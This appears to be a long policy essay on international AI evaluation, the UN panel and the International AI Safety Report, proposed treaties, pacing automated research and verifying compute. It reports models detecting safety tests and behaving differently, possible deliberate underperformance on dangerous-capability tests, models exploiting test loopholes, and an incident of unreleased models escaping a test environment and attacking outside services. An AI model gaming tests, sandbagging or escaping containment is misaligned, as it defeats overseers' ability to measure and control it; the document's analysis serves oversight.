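Most evidence about what AI can do starts with an evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Testers decide what they want to find out and choose suitable tasks, often from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). They also decide which tools the model may use and how much computing power it gets. Then they run the model, keep logs and score its answers.

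In July 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on these steps, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of the guidance is about making evaluations comparable, because seemingly minor settings can change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will record about 89%. Both measurements are correct, but a rule that applied to models scoring above 50% would cover this model only in the second institute's country.

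The guidance also covers capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers might rewrite the instructions, provide better tools or let the model reason for longer. If they do this badly, the model will seem weaker than it is. A low score on a dangerous task therefore shows only that these testers could not get the model to do it, and a more persistent attacker might succeed.

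Institutes in the network have published advice on related problems. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, since people use products that combine a model with tools and other software. The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited time first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light tests and test further only where they find a signal.

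An international assessment draws on research published by institutes and academics, and on the portion of their results that developers publish. A team of writers reviews this literature, outside experts comment on the drafts, and the finished report goes to governments. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted that the first such assessment had no way to incorporate classified or proprietary data. Much of the best information about frontier models is proprietary, so even a careful review of published research can miss what developers already know.

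### Why test results can mislead

Test scores can give a wrong picture of what a model can do. The model may have memorised the answers because the test was in its training data, or the test may be so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks. The United Nations panel reported both problems and described how quickly hard tests become easy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

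A less familiar problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI (2026), compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

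The gap may depend on what purpose the models inferred for the tests. It was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. Testers therefore can't correct for the gap by subtracting a standard margin from every score, because the size of the error depends on how each model interprets each test.

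Chinese developers have the same difficulty. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. This might be a good subject for joint research, since both countries need a solution and neither would give away much by working on one.

Deliberate underperformance is harder for rivals to discuss. The United Nations panel warned that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions from people. A developer could give such instructions to hide a capability from foreign inspectors. Examining the model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty is a possible defence, but it requires much deeper access than developers usually give outsiders.

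Even a sound result soon goes out of date. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, an accurate figure is too low by a factor of 3 to 8 a year later.

### The main efforts to build common evidence

Three international efforts now produce evidence about advanced AI for governments. The United States and China take part in them very unevenly.

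| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Safety Summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Founded in November 2024 |
| Members | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 experts from 37 countries | Institutes from nine countries and the EU |
| Work | Reviews research on emerging risks | Reviews research on benefits and risks outside the military field | Runs joint tests and writes guidance |
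| United States | Nominated no adviser | Voted against the panel's appointment, though two members are American | Member |
| China | Nominated an adviser | Voted in favour, and two members are Chinese | Not a member |

In 2023, the United Kingdom worked with other governments to launch the scientific report now called the International AI Safety Report. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have full control of the text and make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out some subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright.

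Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, but were improving in relevant abilities such as working on their own.

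Their most important finding for governments may be that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. They call this an "evaluation gap". Safety testing had also become harder since the previous edition, because models more often recognised tests and found loopholes in them.

A yearly report is slow for this field, so the team added shorter Key Updates. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates them to 15 October and 25 November 2025.

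The UN panel has a wider remit and more formal ties to governments. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

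The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It found that AI is progressing rapidly, that power is concentrated in a few companies and countries, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The questions it could not yet answer with confidence included how far AI makes it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to create a pandemic, and whether existing governance measures work. The next annual report is due in time for the second UN Global Dialogue in May 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects before then.

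Governments should be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads both projects, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for some of its central points, including the weakness of outside checks on developers. The overlap helps keep their terms consistent, but an error in the safety report could easily carry over into the panel's report.

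The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tests models as well as reviewing written evidence about them. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, along with the UK's new role as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes a narrower ambition, but that ambition suits the goal of a shared understanding well, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it.

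The network ran joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United Nations panel reported that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A government that relies on English-language tests may therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own citizens.

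The third exercise tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI's list of participants for this exercise includes every member of the network except the United States. These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. They have given members practice in working together, but they do not replace regular joint assessments of the newest models before release.

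### Who sees a model before its release?

Governments mostly depend on developers for early access. According to the United Nations panel, the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also design most of the safety tests.

The United States has two arrangements for early access. The first is a set of evaluation agreements between CAISI and five developers, two dating from 2024 and three that CAISI announced in May 2026. The second is a voluntary scheme of up to 30 days' access, which President Trump created on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and expressly rules out compulsory licences or approvals.

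The order does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only evaluation-related purpose it gives for the 30 days is identifying which models it covers. Officials might still use the time for tests, and a month would be longer than the few days that some outside testers had in 2025. But the 30 days are a maximum, and a developer in a hurry to release a model can offer less time or decline altogether.

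As Tanner and colleagues describe them, neither arrangement entitles foreign governments to see the results. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, but its stated partners are companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Allies may learn more through private channels, and the British and American institutes have tested models together. Most other governments have to rely on what developers publish, what the US government chooses to tell them, and tests they can run after release. The classified process could make sharing harder, since even the reason for putting a model on the list may be secret.

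Publishing everything would be dangerous, because detailed results on hacking or weapons could help people misuse a model. Canada's institute suggests that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold sensitive test material and successful ways of getting round safeguards. A foreign government could then judge whether a test was sound without receiving instructions for an attack. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators and institutions.

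### How independent is the UN panel?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not shown its independence from industry or governments. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on wealth from the technology sector. It does not state how much they gave or on what conditions, and there are no published declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They want the panel to follow bodies such as the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database.

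The panel has some protection from outside influence. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help draft answer to the panel on content. But that promise doesn't show whether a member has a financial interest in an AI company. Publishing members' declarations of interest would take little effort and would remove an easy excuse for rejecting the findings.

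When states negotiated the UN's AI panel, they disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a modest role for governments in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Ressa addressed this at the United Nations briefing that launched the report, calling the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". All 40 members could accept the findings, so governments will find it hard to dismiss them as one faction's opinion. But a government planning for bad outcomes also needs to know how many members feared something worse,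 and why. The panel could publish both the agreed minimum and the range of views above it.

Another complaint is that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet takes much of its evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel could explain better how it accounts for this. It cannot fully solve the problem, because it has no models of its own to test and no right to demand access to those of developers.

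### Should scientists recommend policy?

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

This is a sensible division of labour for a new panel with members from rival countries. A Chinese and an American scientist may be able to agree that tests are unreliable, even though their governments would never agree on who should inspect whom. The drawback is that officials in a small ministry may know that a problem is serious but not which responses are realistic. The panel could compare the likely effects of several options without choosing one.

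Avoiding recommendations doesn't remove every political judgement either. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel gave more space to catastrophic risks from frontier AI than to the existing harms of ordinary systems, without explaining how it chose its priorities. Neutrality also hasn't won over every government, since the United States voted against the panel before it had written anything.

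### One report or two?

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single organisation could produce an assessment of AI that was fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted. Involving more governments makes the findings more acceptable to them, but it slows the work and can weaken the conclusions. The paper gives the example of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where representatives of 195 governments approve summaries line by line and the whole process typically takes five to seven years.

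Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on risk while failing to gain the legitimacy that the UN can offer. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment on a cycle of several years, with deep involvement from governments. Independent scientists elsewhere would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

There are now two reports. The safety report fits their plan fairly well, and its narrower scope in 2026 brings it closer. The UN report differs from the one they recommended, since scientists lead the panel and it wrote its first report in a few months. The warning about diluted content looks wrong so far, given that Tucker and colleagues complain of too much emphasis on catastrophic risk. The warning about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. The top layer of shared understanding requires governments to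 show which findings they accept, and line-by-line approval forces them to do so, whereas an independent report can reach every government without requiring a response.

The IPCC's method would still be a poor choice for advanced AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling even every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold during one six-year IPCC cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a faster compromise, in which working groups would publish reports twice a year, with extra ones on urgent topics, and a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The safety report has already shown that objections can be recorded without delaying publication. Ireland's representative noted a concern that the 2024 interim edition was too negative in tone, but it was still published.

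### What if clear evidence comes too late?

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may be unable to prevent damage from AI. The United Nations panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It suggests harder and more realistic tests, better methods for examining what happens inside models, and continued measurement after release. These would shorten the wait for evidence, though some would be expensive and few organisations have invested enough in them.

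Even with better measurement, governments would have to decide how much evidence is enough to require precautions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Governments could agree on a similar rule that requires developers to take precautions until they can show that a model lacks a certain ability.

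Such a rule would sometimes burden developers of harmless models, and rivals would have to trust each other to apply it equally. It would also need a clear standard for showing that an ability is absent, which is difficult when a weak test can make a capable model look safe. Its advantage is that governments can negotiate it before they know which country's model will reach the threshold first.

### How can rivals show that they accept the evidence?

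China has given several signs that it takes the international assessments seriously. It nominated an adviser to the safety report and voted for the UN panel. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Their appearance in law is stronger evidence than a nomination, because a law has consequences at home. It is still unclear how worried Beijing is about the worst cases, and the same participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence.

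The United States has signalled concern mainly through its own testing arrangements and its place in the institute network. A Chinese official could reasonably infer from this that Washington thinks frontier models need to be examined, but not that it accepts the UN panel's findings.

The United States and China could also end up measuring AI capabilities differently. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. It could become a link between Chinese testers and the institute network, or a competing system with its own tests. Some participants in the discussion thought the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents.

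Shared benchmarks are a modest way to start. Ian Reynolds proposes them for military AI as a confidence-building measure, a planned step that lowers tension between states. His paper, *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One of his examples is a test to confirm that AI in a nuclear early-warning system works as expected and cannot trigger an accidental launch. The UN panel can't help here because the resolution that created it excludes military uses.

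Reynolds acknowledges that states may conceal systems that perform badly, or stay out of the scheme to avoid revealing what they have. Two governments could partly solve this problem by agreeing on the tests and running them in private. Neither would learn the other's results, but each would know that the other could discover a dangerous fault in its own system.

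## What would states agree on to make AI development reliable, and how could they check it?

Two governments that accept the same evidence about AI must still decide what to promise each other. They could agree to anything from exchanging reports to stopping all work on the most capable systems. When a promise is harder to keep, each side wants more proof that the other is keeping it.

The table lists seven commitments, from least to most demanding. States would make them to each other, but companies build most frontier models, so a government could break a commitment just by failing to enforce its own rules.

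| Commitment | The promise | Who carries it out | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | To disclose large training runs, risk assessments and serious incidents | Developers tell their government, which tells the others | A missing, late or false report |
| Common technical standards | To test and secure models by the same methods | Governments adopt the standards and developers follow them | Releasing a model without the agreed tests |
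| Capability thresholds | To add safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability | Developers, under their government's supervision | Carrying on without the safeguards, or hiding a test result |
| Safety cases | To show that a model's risks are acceptable before going further | Developers make the case and a regulator judges it | Going ahead without approval, or leaving out unfavourable evidence |
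| Pacing | To limit the speed of AI research done by AI | Every state with frontier developers, at the same time | Running more automated research than the limit allows |
| Joint development | To build the most powerful models only in a shared laboratory | Member states, which forbid rival projects at home | A national or private project above the agreed size |
| Halt | To stop work towards superintelligence | All member states, for everyone within their borders | Any forbidden training run or research |

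Stricter commitments depend on reporting, because nobody can enforce a limit on training runs they don't know about. One example of a proposed reporting duty is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that came before the US Congress in July 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models that only their own staff use.

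The joint AI committee of two long-established bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, could write common standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews alternatives. AI safety institutes could write the standards more quickly, but other states might see them as less legitimate. Robert Trager and colleagues propose giving standards more force by having an international body certify whole countries and requiring certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

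A capability threshold creates a duty to act when a model gets a certain test result, but it is hard to decide which result should count. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer hard biology questions and still be little help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it.

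A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risks stay below a maximum set by the regulator. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for damage to a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will escape control. AISI has published a sketch of a safety case for one danger, offensive hacking, based on showing that a model lacks the necessary ability. Once models acquire that ability, developers have to show instead that their safeguards are good enough.

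Joint development would go further by taking the most powerful models out of national control. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is harder to negotiate than a rule each state applies at home, because rivals would have to share the advantage they are competing for.

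### What binds developers today

Most of the commitments that exist in December 2026 are light, voluntary or both. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. This is quite a heavy commitment on paper, but the signatories chose their own thresholds and face no penalty under the document for ignoring them. Brundage observed that three of the leading companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

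The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is still voluntary after its update in May 2026, so a company that files no report breaks no law.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, but not to a model that a company keeps for its own use elsewhere.

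In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IFP found a large gap in both laws, because neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

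### A treaty that starts with a compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these commitments in a "conditional AI safety treaty". Development could continue unless auditors found a reason to stop it. The treaty's trigger would be the amount of computing power, or "compute", used in training. AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as the technology changed.

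The institutes or other public bodies would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and would have to include the United States and China.

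Compute is an attractive trigger for regulation because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because it depends on chips that few companies make. But it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Proposals for international agreements set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that little is known about how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model.

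Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. One estimate, from a proposal for a halt discussed below, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the treaty set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and this was exactly right at the time, a developer could build an equally capable model four years later with about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. IFP thinks the rate may be at least tenfold a year, in which case 10²¹ FLOP would be enough. The institutes could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more developers under the treaty, many of them harmless.

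Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, by refining it after training or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this extra compute. Scholefield and colleagues accept these limits and treat the threshold as an initial filter for choosing which models to audit. That is a reasonable use for a crude measure, as long as the institutes can also audit a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The treaty would let them add other measures for this purpose.

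The audits are a bigger problem than the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues report that AISI itself has said evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Yet the treaty they propose would require the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and would require a pause if the institutes determined that it does. In many real cases, auditors would be neither convinced that the risk is acceptable nor able to show that it isn't. Negotiators would need to decide whether such cases require a pause, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake will argue that doubt is not a reason to stop.

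US politics has also moved away from this design. The institutes would need authority to trigger a pause, but the executive order of June 2026 explicitly rules out mandatory approvals.

### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to pursue activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how close a given step would come to the danger point.

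A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that inspectors can apply before it is too late. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. It therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would apply the ban by checking compliance with the numerical limits.

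| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | One threshold, which the institutes set and revise | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Above the top limit | Development continues under audit | Training is illegal |
| Research on algorithms | No ban | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who decides | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing | A council that starts with the United States and China, each with a veto |

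The ban would prohibit training any new model with as much computation as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use existing models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

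A limit on compute alone would not work for long, since better algorithms would let smaller training runs reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. They point to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like that could make the treaty ineffective with little warning.

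The halt would last until researchers had a track record of solving misalignment problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up benefits from better AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give governments powers they could abuse. They also accept that the political will does not exist. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all this, and that racing to superintelligence could concentrate power even more dangerously.

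The argument is strong for a reader who accepts the 10% risk estimate. A government that puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or that expects safety research to keep up, has little reason to sign. Many AI developers hope that AI itself will do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because an AI capable of solving the problem might already be too dangerous to trust.

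Scher and colleagues' argument against waiting also applies to the conditional treaty. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, and by then more chips have spread around the world. Under a conditional treaty, this may happen before auditors find the danger. But the treaty's first steps, such as security audits and reporting by cloud companies, are possible now. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and building towards their proposed halt in stages, so governments need not choose between the two plans in the early years.

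### Pacing automated research

Governments could limit the speed of AI progress, a middle option between auditing individual models and stopping development altogether. The idea gained support in 2026 because companies were handing more of their own research to AI. If AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, their abilities could improve faster than anyone could test them.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,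 and both companies endorsed the letter. In an early count, roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This wording helps explain why so many senior people signed, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger, and said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than the letter in one respect, telling reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as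 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

IFP examined the letter's claims that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace development would help. It found the most evidence for the first. In one open-ended safety project at Anthropic, the company's models improved performance by 97% in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. It was less clear whether automation was already speeding up AI progress overall. The research group Epoch AI saw no acceleration in its benchmarks as of August 2026, though in November it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend.

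IFP considered the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and thought "pacing" too vague to be a policy. Under its own if-then version, experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences or products that use existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today, but without weekly leaps in hacking ability.

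This is a better starting point for negotiation than a general slowdown, because people who doubt that the threshold will ever be reached would expect to give up little by accepting the rule. The threshold is hard to measure, however, because a government would need to know how much of a company's research AI is doing, and companies disclose this only when they choose to. To address this, IFP proposes expanding CAISI to a budget of at least $84 million a year, placing its staff inside the companies and having it draft guidelines in advance.

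IFP also recommends that the United States use its AI risk dialogue with China, which dates from September 2026, to work on common guidelines. Researchers from American organisations and from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have already jointly proposed minimum safeguards for AI that does AI research, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

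### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Many people at the leading companies want the option to slow down, but competition law is one obstacle to the companies arranging a slowdown themselves. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law even if they mean well, because customers lose the benefit of competition.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

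The plaintiffs object to collective restraint without public authority. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. Whether public statements of support amount to an agreement is for the court to decide, but the suit alone gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of such talks.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

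A waiver would remove the legal risk, but the companies would still have no reliable way to tell whether competitors were complying, and the agreement would not bind developers that chose not to join. An American law could bind every company in the country. IFP thinks the government could enforce such a law with existing methods, but warns that American companies might be at a disadvantage to Chinese ones if the United States acted alone.

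### Checking compliance, step by step

Verification means checking whether a state has declared all its important chips and whether it uses them as it promised. The steps below begin with declarations and end with disputes, and each covers some of the gaps left by the one before.

Each state would first declare its AI chips, their owners and their locations, and developers would register large training runs. Inspectors could check new chips against factory records because so few companies are involved in making them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, states could halt production at these few companies' factories.

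Chips already in use are much harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

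Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. They reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft treaty would regulate clusters about 600 times smaller. Using the draft's figure for chip speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks if it ran perfectly, and in perhaps a month in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. This is a bigger problem for a strict halt than for a treaty aimed at the largest runs.

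Confirming that declared chips have stayed where they should be is easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits by inspectors as established but invasive, and video inspections as fairly well established. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Governments could test this method in export enforcement before any treaty depends on it.

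Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a new model and running an existing one put different demands on power and networks, so meters can help tell them apart. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If an inspector later asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The inspector would not need to trust the owner's chips, though the fingerprint would presumably not reveal results that someone took out of the data centre on a disk.

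None of these monitoring technologies is mature. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It proposes prize competitions in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without the others noticing, and a pilot data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it, because inspectors who cannot tell safe work from dangerous work would have to stop both. They could do that reliably, since a single switch can cut the power to a whole facility.

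Physical inspection is the most dependable tool available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot show what happens between visits. Stricter audits, with surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

If a treaty restricts research, inspectors also need to examine training methods and data. Under MIRI's draft, larger training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that, if the rules limited training on text written by AI, inspectors could scan the data for it. The paper acknowledges that such reviews cover only monitored chips. A state could still develop and use a new method in a secret data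 centre.

Interviews with AI researchers may reveal things that inspecting machines does not. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Protection for whistleblowers would help, though it would do little in a country where informants risk prison. Interviews will become less useful if AI takes over the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who could talk about it.

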